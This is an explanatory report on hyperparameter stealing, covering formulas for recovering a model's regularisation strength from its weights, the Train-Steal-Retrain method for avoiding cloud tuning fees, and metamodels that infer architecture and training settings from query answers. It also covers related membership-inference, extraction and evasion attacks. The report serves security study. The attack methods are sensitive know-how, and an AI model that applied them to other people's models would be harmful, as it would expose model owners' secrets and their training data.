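# Hyperparameter stealing attacks and their use in grey-box attacks on machine learning models

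## What are hyperparameters, and what does a grey-box attacker know?

A hyperparameter is a setting the builder of a machine learning model chooses before or outside training, such as the number of layers in a neural network or the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network's weights. Many owners keep these settings secret. A hyperparameter stealing attack recovers them from the model's outputs, its weights or the hardware it runs on. The settings have some value in themselves, and an attacker who knows them may also be able to attack the same model more effectively. An attack that starts from such partial inside knowledge is called a grey-box attack. It falls between attacks in which the attacker can only query the model and attacks in which the attacker knows every detail of it.

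### Parameters and settings

A small network that sorts images of handwritten digits might take 784 numbers as input, one for each pixel in a 28 × 28 image. A hidden layer of 100 units combines them, and an output layer turns the result into ten scores, one per digit. Every connection has a weight and every unit adds a constant, so there are 784 × 100 + 100 of these numbers in the hidden layer and 100 × 10 + 10 in the output layer, or 79,510 in all. These weights and constants are the model's parameters. Training sets them automatically by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce the errors on labelled examples.

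The network's designer, on the other hand, chooses its layout. The single hidden layer, its 100 units and the function each unit applies to its input are architecture hyperparameters. They determine which parameters exist. With 200 hidden units, the same network would have 159,010 parameters.

Training hyperparameters control how the weights reach their final values. They include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the batch size (how many examples go into one adjustment), the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into adjustments) and the regularisation strength, written λ. Two networks trained with different batch sizes have the same 79,510 parameters with different values, so the batch size is not obvious from looking at the finished network.

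λ will matter most in what follows. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}) = L(\mathbf{X}, \mathbf{y}, \mathbf{w}) + \lambda R(\mathbf{w})$$

Here **w** stands for the weights, **X** and **y** for the training examples and their labels, L for the error on those examples, and R for a penalty on large weights, often the sum of their squares. The penalty discourages overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.10 and a sum of squares of 300, and another has an error of 0.15 and a sum of squares of 100. With λ = 0.0001, the totals are 0.13 and 0.16, so the first set is better. With λ = 0.001, they are 0.40 and 0.25, so the second is better. λ therefore affects every weight in the finished model,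 so someone who has the weights may be able to work out λ from them.

Language models have another group of hyperparameters, the decoding settings, which act after training, each time the model produces text. The model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, while a temperature of 0.5, with the same model weights, gives about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Some providers let users set the temperature, so an attacker does not need to steal it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy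 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats query access as richer or poorer depending on, among other things, whether users have such control and whether the service returns token probabilities along with the text.

### Why owners keep settings secret

Finding good settings takes a lot of computation. To choose λ, the builder usually uses cross-validation, which means splitting the training data into, say, ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and rotating until each part has served as the test set. The builder repeats this for every candidate value, so twenty candidates take 200 training runs before the final one. Tuning several settings together multiplies the number of candidates. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) describes digit classifiers that differ in eight architecture and training settings, each with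 two to four options, for a total of 2,592 combinations. At the reported training time of about five minutes per network, an exhaustive search would keep one graphics processor busy for nine days, even though digit recognition is one of the least computationally demanding tasks in the field.

Cloud services have charged for hyperparameter search. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, describes two training modes at Amazon and Microsoft. Customers pay less if they supply the hyperparameters themselves; otherwise the service searches for good values and does not disclose them. Wang and Gong point out that the search procedure may itself be a trade secret. A novel architecture also has resale value, since a competitor can reuse it for a different task.

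Owners also keep model internals hidden because they fear attack, a reason Oh and colleagues give alongside intellectual property. How well secrecy protects a model is open to dispute. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, note that attacks which carry over from one model to another weaken secrecy as a defence, but their own tests suggest that this is harder to achieve than earlier work had implied. They also observe that security firms tend to hide the features their models use (such as the measured properties of a file) more than the learning algorithm, so λ may be a less important secret for these firms than the features.

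### Degrees of knowledge

In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who has the weights but not the training data. Many grey-box attackers also have data from the same distribution as the training data.

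One word for so wide a range causes trouble. Suciu and colleagues found a "black-box" attacker in one paper who knew the model's full set of features, and a "black-box" attacker in another who had only the raw data. A commercial malware detector might combine a published architecture, private training data and a mixture of known and undisclosed features, and neither extreme label fits someone who attacks it. Their FAIL framework replaces the single scale with four:

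- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker knows.
- Algorithms: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including its class, the training procedure and the learned parameters.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker holds.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage describes what the attacker controls, while the other three describe what the attacker knows. The framework is too coarse for hyperparameters because it groups the network's architecture, training settings and trained weights under Algorithms, and an attacker can know any one of these without the others. It is more useful here to consider separately what the attacker knows about the architecture, training procedure, data and weights.

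The separation also clears up a disagreement between the sources about white-box access. Oliynyk and colleagues call access white-box when the attacker knows the architecture and weights, even if the training settings are secret. NIST's definition requires the attacker to know the hyperparameters too.

| What the attacker has | Label under Vassilev and colleagues | Label under Oliynyk and colleagues |
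|---|---|---|
| Queries only | black-box | black-box |
| Architecture, no weights | grey-box | grey-box |
| Architecture, training settings and similar data, no weights | grey-box | grey-box |
| Architecture and weights, no training settings or data | grey-box | white-box |
| Everything except λ | grey-box | white-box |
| Everything | white-box | white-box |

The row with everything except λ describes the attacker in Wang and Gong's work, who knows the training data and the algorithm and either has the weights or extracts them first. NIST's labels fit this subject better because the other scheme has no name for an attacker who has the weights but not the hyperparameters.

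### The attacks that might benefit

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data of the target model, the deployed model under attack. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when the training data come from patients with a rare disease. The attack relies on the fact that models often give more confident outputs on records they were trained on. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known version in *Privacy in Deep Learning*. The attacker first trains shadow models to imitate the target, knowing which records are in the shadow models' training data. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs, and applies it to the target's outputs. Another version, which takes much less computation, flags a record as a member if the target's error on it falls below a threshold.

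Two rates measure an attack's success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attack that flags 100 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members has a TPR of 10 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. It misses most members, but nearly all the records it flags are members. Vassilev and colleagues report that the threshold attack and the original shadow-model attack have about the same precision at low false positive rates, although the shadow-model attack can require thousands of trained models. Whoever trains those shadow models has to choose hyperparameters for them.

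Model extraction means reproducing the target's parameters or its behaviour. To reproduce the behaviour, an attacker sends inputs to the target, records the outputs and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the substitute and the target make the same prediction, including the target's mistakes. An attacker can sometimes solve equations for the parameters instead. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, one such method takes one to four queries per parameter, depending on the type of model. At that rate, the digit network would take about 80,000 to 320,000 queries. The attacker must already know the architecture, because they could not write down the equations without knowing that the hidden layer has 100 units.

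An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model misclassify it. Submitting one to the model is an evasion attack. An attacker with white-box access computes the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, and uses it to choose the alteration. The two main methods without such access are to estimate useful changes from many queries, or to build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that the target misclassifies it too. Transfer happens often enough to be a practical threat, and researchers explain it partly by the similar boundaries that different models have between classes.

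A side channel leaks information through measurable effects of running a program, such as its running time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic radiation. If the digit network had 200 hidden units, each prediction would take roughly twice as many multiplications, and an attacker with a precise enough clock might detect the difference. Most of these methods require some access to the machine or its surroundings, which an ordinary customer of a cloud service does not have.

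Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about training data, and it will come up as a defence. An algorithm A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With δ = 0, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and 2.72 when ε = 1. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. At that value the factor exceeds 300 million, so the formal bound guarantees very little. A small positive δ allows for a slight chance that the stricter bound fails. The usual way to achieve DP in machine learning is to add random noise during training. DP limits membership inference by definition, but it protects the records and not the model, so it doesn't guarantee protection against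 model extraction or keep λ or the number of layers secret.

### Two senses of the term, and a claim to test

Wang and Gong introduced the term "hyperparameter stealing attacks" for attacks that estimate the value of λ in an objective function of the form shown earlier. They left the architecture, the batch size and the dropout rate (the fraction of units that training switches off at random) to future work. Mireshghallah and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for attacks that find either the regularisation strength or the architecture. Oh and colleagues do not use the phrase. They train a metamodel, a classifier that predicts another model's settings from that model's outputs, and call those settings "model attributes", which include the size and choice of the training set.

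The rest of this report uses "hyperparameter stealing" in the broad sense of inferring any hidden setting, which includes estimating λ. The term does not cover inferring facts about the training data, which count as the attacker's knowledge of data. Because the term is so broad, success against one setting is little evidence of success against another. Counting layers and estimating λ to four digits, for example, are different problems and require different access.

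Much of the interest in these attacks comes from the claim that an attacker can recover the settings and then use them to run a stronger attack. Oh and colleagues made an early version of this claim when they reported that revealed internals help produce more effective adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues likewise say that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. But their argument concerns architecture and weights, and it does not automatically apply to training settings. Someone who already has the weights can compute gradients for an evasion attack without knowing λ, the batch size or the optimiser.

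Training settings are more likely to help an attacker who lacks the weights and has to train shadow or substitute models. Even then, it is unclear how closely those models must match the target's training setup. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a membership inference attack by Salem and colleagues that works almost as well without knowledge of the target's structure. A test of the two-step claim therefore needs to compare an attacker who steals the hyperparameters first with one who guesses ordinary settings, or tries a few, and puts the saved effort into more queries or shadow models.

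## How can the regularisation strength be calculated from a trained model?

λ leaves a measurable trace in the weights at which training settles. A small change to any weight there alters both the error on the training examples and the penalty, and the two effects cancel. How much penalty it takes to cancel a given change in error depends on λ, so anyone who can compute both effects can solve for it. Wang and Gong turned this into an attack that needs no training runs, only one pass over the training data and some arithmetic.

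### From a zero gradient to an estimate

The gradient of the objective is a list of slopes, one per weight, each showing how fast the objective rises as that weight grows. At a minimum every slope is zero, because otherwise a small step in some direction would lower the objective further. Write **b** for the slopes of the error L and **a** for the slopes of the penalty R. The condition for a minimum is then

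$$\mathbf{b} + \lambda \mathbf{a} = \mathbf{0}$$

The attacker has the weights, the training data and the formula for the objective, so they can compute every entry of **a** and **b**. The only unknown is then λ, and each weight gives one equation for it. The digit network described earlier would give up to 79,510 equations.

At an exact minimum, any one equation with a non-zero aᵢ would be enough, since λ = −bᵢ/aᵢ. Training usually stops slightly short of the minimum, so the equations disagree a little. Wang and Gong use least squares, which picks the λ that makes the sum of all the (bᵢ + λaᵢ)² as small as possible. The derivative of that sum with respect to λ is 2(**a**ᵀ**b** + λ**a**ᵀ**a**), where **a**ᵀ**b** means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

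$$\hat{\lambda} = -(\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{a})^{-1}\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{b}$$

The minus sign is there because the two gradients point in opposite directions at a minimum.

### Ridge regression, with numbers

Ridge regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With one record in each column of **X**, the objective and its gradient are

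$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}) = \|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{X}^T\mathbf{w}\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}) = 2\mathbf{X}(\mathbf{X}^T\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{y}) + 2\lambda\mathbf{w}$$

Dividing by two and setting the result to zero gives **a** = **w** and **b** = **X**(**X**ᵀ**w** − **y**).

For example, a model is trained with λ = 1 on two records, (2, 0) with label 5 and (0, 1) with label 3. The gradient is zero when 5w₁ = 10 and 2w₂ = 3, so the model learns **w** = (2, 1.5). It predicts 4 for the first record and 1.5 for the second, so the errors (prediction minus label) are −1 and −1.5. Multiplying each record's features by its error and adding the results gives **b** = (−2, −1.5). Then **a**ᵀ**b** = −4 − 2.25 = −6.25 and **a**ᵀ**a** = 6.25, so the formula gives λ̂ = 1.

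Other algorithms change only **a** and **b**. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, the error term becomes **b** = **X**(**h** − **y**), where **h** is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the squared penalty gives **a** = 2**w**. Kernel methods compare records through a similarity function and store one coefficient per training record, so they give one equation per record instead of one per feature. The elastic net has two penalties with separate strengths, so **a** gains a second column, and the same least-squares step returns both strengths. For a neural network with one hidden layer, Wang and Gong use only the equations for the output layer's weights. This subset is enough because every slope is zero at a minimum.

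### Penalties and losses with corners

Some objectives have corners, where the slope is undefined. The lasso, for example, is linear regression with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The slope of |w| is −1 below zero and +1 above it, with a corner at zero, and the lasso typically sets many weights to exactly zero. Wang and Gong therefore discard the equations for those weights.

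Trained on the two records above, a lasso with λ = 8 learns **w** = (1.5, 0). For the first weight, the slope of the squared error is −8 and the slope of the penalty is 1, so λ̂ = 8. For the second weight, the slope of the error is −6. Because this weight is zero, a minimum only requires that the slope of the error be no larger than λ in size, which gives a lower bound of 6 for λ. An attacker who treated the penalty's slope there as 1 would average the two equations and get 7 instead of 8. If λ is 20 or more, both weights are zero and the attack cannot calculate λ.

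The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two classes, has its corner in the loss. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y**w**ᵀ**x**) for a record **x** with label y = ±1. The slope is −y**x** when y**w**ᵀ**x** is below 1, zero when it is above 1, and undefined at exactly 1. Wang and Gong leave out the records at the corner and calculate **b** from those below it. This omission differs from the one in the lasso, although they present the two as the same kind. Dropping a record removes a term from every equation, whereas dropping a weight removes one equation and leaves the others correct.

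The method can fail on a training set of one record, with x = 1 and y = 1. If λ = 0.25, the objective max(0, 1 − w) + 0.25w² has its minimum at w = 1, which is the corner of the hinge loss. That leaves no record to contribute to **b**, so the formula returns λ̂ = 0. No formula could recover λ from this weight, because every positive λ up to 0.5 gives the same one. When records far outnumber features, usually only a small share of them lie on the corner, which may explain why Wang and Gong still found small errors for support vector machines. The squared hinge loss avoids the problem because it has a derivative everywhere.

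### How errors in the weights carry over

Wang and Gong prove two theorems about the attack's accuracy. The first is that the attack recovers λ exactly if the weights are an exact minimum. The proof substitutes **b** = −λ**a** into the formula, and everything except λ cancels. It therefore assumes that the gradient exists at the minimum, which is not true in the hinge example.

The second theorem covers weights that miss the nearest minimum **w*** by a small amount Δ**w**:

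$$\hat{\lambda} \approx \lambda + \sum_i s_i \, \Delta w_i$$

Here sᵢ is the slope of the estimate with respect to weight i at the minimum. When the errors in the weights are small, the error in λ̂ is roughly proportional to them, and the terms left out of the formula shrink with their square. In ridge regression the slopes are −**Xy**/‖**w***‖², which is (−1.6, −0.48) in the worked example. If the true first weight is 2, the theorem's linear approximation and the full formula both give an estimate of 0.984 when the attacker has 2.01, and 0.84 when the attacker has 2.1. When the attacker has 3, the linear approximation gives −0.6 and the full formula gives −0.33, neither of which is possible because a regularisation strength cannot be negative.

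Wang and Gong's approximation of the slopes treats the formula's denominator as constant. Here it would give (−0.96, 0), which understates the effect of the first weight and misses that of the second. They are still right that the slopes grow as the weights shrink, so the estimate is sensitive to small changes when the weights are small. A later section covers rounding the weights as a defence. Wang and Gong also checked the theorem on ridge regression with λ = 1 by shifting one weight away from its optimum. The error in λ̂ grew linearly at first and quadratically for larger shifts.

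### Tests on six datasets

The main experiments used six datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, three for regression and three for classification. They range in size from Iris, with 100 records and 4 features, to Bank, with 45,210 records and 16 features. An indoor-location dataset has 529 features. For each algorithm, Wang and Gong set λ to seven values from 10⁻³ to 10³, trained the models with a standard software library and compared the estimate λ̂ with the true value.

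For the regression algorithms, the relative error |λ̂ − λ|/λ was below 10⁻⁴. Ridge regression and its kernel version gave the most accurate estimates because their minimum can be calculated directly, while the other algorithms approach theirs step by step and stop nearby. The attack also worked on neural networks with one hidden layer. In all these tests the attacker had the exact training data, the right objective and the weights at full precision, so the results show that the calculation works under ideal conditions.

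Many services return predictions without revealing the model's weights. In that case, Wang and Gong first extracted the weights from predictions, using an equation-solving method that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016, and then applied the formula. They report results for regression on a diabetes dataset and classification on Iris. The estimates of λ remained accurate because the extracted weights were accurate, as expected from the second theorem.

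### Train-Steal-Retrain

Wang and Gong's proposed use for the stolen value is to save money. A customer of a cloud service that charges for the search for λ can avoid most of that expense in three steps:

1. Upload a small random sample of the data and let the service search for λ and train a model on the sample.
2. Calculate λ from that model's weights.
3. Upload the full dataset with λ already specified, so that the service trains once and does not search.

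The obvious alternative to Train-Steal-Retrain is to train on a sample and keep the resulting model. An unrepresentative sample then harms both λ and the weights, whereas under Train-Steal-Retrain it affects only λ. Wang and Gong found that model performance changes little when λ is slightly off.

In simulations with five-fold cross-validation, ridge regression on the indoor-location data needed a sample of 3 per cent to achieve almost the same prediction error as the full search, with about one-eighth of the computation. A support vector machine on the Bank data needed 1 per cent and ran about 15 times faster. For the same saving on the indoor-location data, a customer who trained only on a sample could use 10 per cent of the records, but the error was about 4 per cent higher. The saving grows with the dataset because the computation needed for the search increases more than proportionally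 with the number of records.

Wang and Gong ran their live-service test on Amazon Machine Learning, which disclosed neither weights nor hyperparameters. They trained logistic regression on half of the Bank data and tested it on the other half. For Train-Steal-Retrain, they sent 200 queries, at $0.0001 each, to extract the weights of the model trained on the sample. Relative accuracy error here means the difference in accuracy from the full search, divided by the full search's accuracy.

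| Method | Share of training data used in the search | Total cost | Relative accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 100% | $1.02 | (baseline) |
| Search and train on a sample | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Train-Steal-Retrain | 3% | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The result supports the economic argument on one dataset, with one figure per method, but it is weaker evidence that the attack can uncover a provider's secret. The λ came from SigOpt, an outside tuning service that Wang and Gong ran themselves through a free account, not from a hidden procedure at Amazon. The 3 per cent sample also contained fewer than 700 records with 16 features each, so an ordinary laptop could have run the whole search. Wang and Gong acknowledge that the strategy is only worthwhile if the customer lacks the computing power or expertise to search locally, a sample is enough to find λ, and the same sample is too small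 to train a good model. They expect these conditions to hold for very large datasets, where even 1 per cent may be too much to process locally.

According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, the company no longer updates the service or accepts new users, so newcomers cannot repeat the test. AWS directs developers to SageMaker AI instead.

### What the attacker must already have

The attack depends heavily on having the exact training data. If the attacker in the worked example has the correct weights but only the first of the two records, then **b** = (−2, 0), and the formula returns 0.64 instead of the true value of 1. With a large dataset, using similar data from the same source could produce a larger error. The contributions of individual records to **b** can be large and mostly cancel, so the attacker has to calculate λ from the small remainder, which would change with different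 records.

This requirement limits how much hyperparameter stealing can add to a grey-box attack. An attacker who has the full training set already knows its members and has no use for membership inference. A cloud service customer who supplied the data fits the assumptions much better than an outsider who wants to learn about it.

The same equation can also be used to recover unknown data from known weights. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) starts from the zero-gradient condition for a network trained with weight decay, the usual name for a squared penalty in deep learning. The condition implies that the weights are a sum of gradients, one for each training image, each scaled by a multiplier. The method searches for images and multipliers that reproduce the weights, with λ absorbed into the multipliers. It recovered recognisable training images from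 small networks, including a convolutional network (a type designed for images). In principle, an attacker who started with no data could then obtain λ, up to sign, by dividing the slope of the loss at a recovered image by that image's multiplier. This would require very good reconstructions, and *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the theory of when such methods find the true data is still incomplete.

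The attacker also has to know the algorithm, including whether its objective sums or averages the errors. If the objective in the worked example averaged the squared errors over the two records instead of adding them, the same weights would correspond to λ = 0.5. With 10,000 records, an attacker who made the wrong assumption would get λ wrong by a factor of 10,000. Wang and Gong concede that their attack fails if the algorithm is unknown, and that recovering the algorithm and λ together may be impossible in some cases. If logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another produce identical weights from the same data, the attacker can't tell from the weights which algorithm was used.

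When the weights do not coincide exactly, a wrong guess leaves equations that don't quite balance. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use the zero-gradient equation to study how training works, not to attack it, and they propose a score for the fit:

$$R^2_{\text{grad}} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{b} + \hat{\lambda}\mathbf{a}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

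A perfect match scores 1. They warn that a high score does not prove that the attacker has assumed the right penalty. In the worked example, an attacker who mistook the ridge model for a lasso would have **b** = (−4, −3) and **a** = (1, 1), and would estimate λ̂ = 3.5 with a score of 0.98. An attacker would have more opportunity to notice the mismatch in a model with thousands of weights than in this one, which has only two.

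### Networks that never reach a minimum

Everything so far assumes that training ends at or near a minimum. Let **r** = **b** + λ**a** be the gradient that remains when training stops. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$\hat{\lambda} = \lambda - \frac{\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{r}}{\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{a}}$$

If the component of **r** along **a** is as large as λ**a**, the estimate is off by λ. The penalty's gradient is often small because λ is small, so even a small leftover gradient can be larger than it.

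Large networks can finish training with a large gradient. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the gradient over the whole training set during four training tasks. With well-performing optimisers, the gradient shrank for a small image dataset and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for the language model GPT-2 and rose for the large image collection ImageNet, even though the models kept improving. If these measurements leave out the penalty, they do not show whether training reached a minimum, since **b** alone is non-zero even at a regularised minimum.

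The network's structure can also be an obstacle. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) shows that networks with weight decay may have only "trivial" stationary points (points where the gradient is zero) near the path that training follows. This is because many networks contain normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's output to a standard size. Doubling all the weights in such a layer doesn't change the predictions, but the penalty still favours smaller weights, so the gradient can be zero only if those weights are all zero.

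If scaling **w** does not affect the error, the slope of the error in the direction of **w** is zero, so **w**ᵀ**b** = 0. With a squared penalty, **a** is a multiple of **w**, and the formula returns λ̂ = 0 for normalised layers whatever λ the owner chose. The attacker would have to rely on layers without normalisation, and even there training may not have reached a zero gradient. Some popular optimisers, such as AdamW, also shrink the weights directly in each update and have no penalty term in the objective, so **b** + λ**a** = **0** does not describe the point where they converge.

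### Early stopping, dropout and other settings

Rudoler and colleagues provide the most direct test of the equation in deeper networks. They trained networks of several layers with both an absolute-value and a squared penalty, using 36 combinations of strengths and ten datasets for each. The estimates were quite accurate for intermediate strengths, but very weak penalties had too little effect on the weights to measure. Strong penalties pushed many weights close to zero, where the smoothed version of the absolute-value penalty used in the experiment behaves like the squared penalty, so the method could not distinguish the two. The usable range was therefore narrower than the one Wang and Gong found for simpler models.

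The same work shows that the formula can give a positive λ̂ even when training used no penalty. Stopping training early keeps the weights small, much as a penalty does. In the two-record example, with gradient descent starting from zero weights, a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0, the formula gives λ̂ = 0.58 after five steps, 0.22 after ten and 0.003 after fifty. Rudoler and colleagues found the same decay in linear regression with 1,000 records and ten features, in close agreement with theory. An attacker who sees only the final weights cannot easily distinguish a moderate λ from early stopping.

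That may not matter for some purposes. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a separate penalty for each of the ten weights, then retrained the regression with these penalties and without early stopping. They obtained exactly the original weights, even though the penalties were not the ones that theory assigns to early stopping. An attacker who only wants to reproduce the model could use an equivalent setting like this, although in this case they would already have the weights.

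For a network trained with dropout, the estimated λ is no substitute for the real setting. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 digit classifiers with various dropout rates and no weight decay. Every estimate of λ was positive, even for the networks trained without dropout, but the fit scores were low for the networks that used it. They then retrained ten of the dropout networks from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the estimated penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35 per cent with dropout, 97.86 per cent with neither, and 97.85 per cent with the estimated penalty (λ around 10⁻⁹). A low fit score gives an attacker some warning of this problem.

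Weights from successive training steps contain more information than the final weights alone. Rudoler and colleagues compared individual training steps with the path that infinitely small steps would follow, and recovered a known side effect of the learning rate, which is equivalent to a penalty on large gradients. They needed the weights before and after each step and already knew the learning rate, so this tested the theory and was not a way to steal the setting. They also point out that open weights do not always come with the training data, objective or optimiser state.

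Most other hyperparameters have no term of their own in the objective, so an attacker cannot solve for them as for λ. Examples are the batch size, the optimiser and the number of trees in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. *(A)iSpy* (2026) obtains the learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, warm-up and batch size, but through compromised training software that passes them to an accomplice. For an attacker without access to the training process, Oliynyk and colleagues point to the metamodel of Oh and colleagues as a way to infer the batch size and optimiser.

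## How can training settings be inferred from a model's answers?

Two networks may classify handwritten digits equally well and still differ in the confidence they assign to their answer for an untidy 4. Part of that difference comes from training settings such as batch size and optimiser, but no formula recovers the settings from the answers. Oh and colleagues therefore learned the connection from examples. They trained thousands of networks with known settings, then fitted a metamodel that predicts the settings from the networks' answers.

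### Training a classifier on classifiers

The attack has four steps:

1. Train many networks on the target's task, each with a known combination of settings.
2. Send all of them the same queries and record their outputs.
3. Train the metamodel to predict each network's settings from its outputs.
4. Send the same queries to the target and feed its outputs to the metamodel.

The attacker contacts the target only in the last step. Suppose networks trained with dropout usually give an untidy 4 a probability of about 0.7 of being a 4, and networks trained without it give about 0.95. A target that returns 0.72 was probably trained with dropout. One image rarely separates networks this clearly, so the metamodel combines the answers to 100 images. A digit network returns ten probabilities per image, or 1,000 numbers in total.

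Let f be one of the attacker's networks, x¹ to xⁿ the queries, and yᵃ the true value of attribute a for that network. If m with weights θ is the metamodel, training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\sum_{a=1}^{12} \ell\left(m_\theta^a\big(f(x^1), \dots, f(x^n)\big),\, y^a\right)\right]$$

The error ℓ is low when the metamodel gives the right option a high probability. The sum is over twelve attributes, and 𝔼 is the average over the attacker's networks. The metamodel is small, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and a separate output layer for each attribute.

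Collecting the networks is most of the work. Eight of the twelve attributes are the settings behind the 2,592 combinations mentioned earlier. They are the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input), the number of convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image), the width of those filters, the number of fully connected layers, whether the network uses dropout, whether it uses max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small block), the optimiser and the batch size. Oh and colleagues also varied which images each network trained on (all 60,000, one of two halves or one of four quarters), which gives 18,144 combinations. They trained 10,000 networks, which took 40 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor).

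They discarded every network with a validation accuracy below 98 per cent, leaving 8,582. They then added ensembles, which combine the outputs of networks that differ only in their random seed, bringing the total to 11,282 classifiers. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used 1,000 as targets.

### Ordinary and crafted queries

The simplest version, kennen-o, sends randomly chosen digit images to the model. The choice of images made little difference to accuracy, which had a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 percentage points across 100 random sets of queries. Accuracy levelled off at around 500 queries, though 100 queries were enough to reach most of that accuracy. It was still rising slowly with the number of training networks when that number reached 5,000.

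A second version, kennen-i, sends one artificial image. In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the attacker's networks stay fixed and the pixels of the image change:

$$\min_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\ell\big(f(x),\, y^a\big)\right]$$

To detect max pooling, for example, the attacker adjusts the image until networks with max pooling classify it as a 1 and networks without max pooling classify it as a 0. The target's answer to that image then predicts whether it uses max pooling. Computing the adjustments requires gradients only from the attacker's own networks. Each image can reveal only one attribute, and that attribute can have no more options than the target has classes.

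The third version, kennen-io, removes both limits by minimising the kennen-o objective jointly over a set of query images and the metamodel's parameters θ. However, the crafted images don't look like digits, so an owner who inspects incoming queries is more likely to notice them.

### What the answers revealed

The table gives the accuracy for the eight settings and the average for all twelve attributes. "Full output" means the target returns a score for every digit, and "top label" means it returns only the most likely digit. Every version sent 100 queries except kennen-i, which sent one.

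| Attribute | Chance | kennen-o, full output | kennen-io, full output | kennen-o, top label | kennen-i, top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 58.8% | 94.8% |
| Dropout | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 56.9% | 77.0% |
| Filter width | 50.0% | 84.6% | 97.7% | 49.9% | 88.5% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 31.2% | 43.5% |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3% | 77.3% | 80.2% | 33.7% | 41.0% |
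| Convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% | 38.9% | 54.5% |
| Optimiser | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 36.1% | 45.7% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% | 39.5% | 52.7% |

The average includes some attributes that are not hyperparameters. Two of them describe the training data, and in 90.0 per cent of cases kennen-o identified which of the seven subsets a network had trained on. For the eight settings alone, kennen-o averages 77.7 per cent and kennen-io 84.4 per cent, against 38.5 per cent by chance.

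Batch size was the hardest of the eight to recover. Even with crafted queries, the metamodel was wrong nearly half the time when choosing among 64, 128 and 256. When wrong, it chose a neighbouring value more often than a distant one, which suggests that similar batch sizes affect the answers in similar ways. These smaller errors may also matter less to an attacker who only needs a rough value.

A model's answers can reveal how it was trained as well as its architecture. kennen-o recovered the optimiser more often than the number of convolutional layers, and dropout almost as often as max pooling. Oh and colleagues list dropout under architecture, but it acts only during training, so it counts as a training hyperparameter here. When they plotted the networks' answers in two dimensions, the networks with dropout formed a visible cluster, as did those trained with the optimiser RMSprop. *The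 Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) followed the probabilities that networks assign as training proceeds. It found that different architectures take distinguishable paths, while the optimiser and the regularisation method change the path little, though small differences can be enough for a classifier trained on thousands of examples.

The metamodel could not have inferred much about the settings from each network's accuracy alone, because median accuracy was between 98.6 and 98.7 per cent for nearly every option of every setting. The clearest exception was the amount of training data. Networks trained on all the images had a median accuracy of 99.0 per cent, while those trained on a quarter of them had 98.5 per cent.

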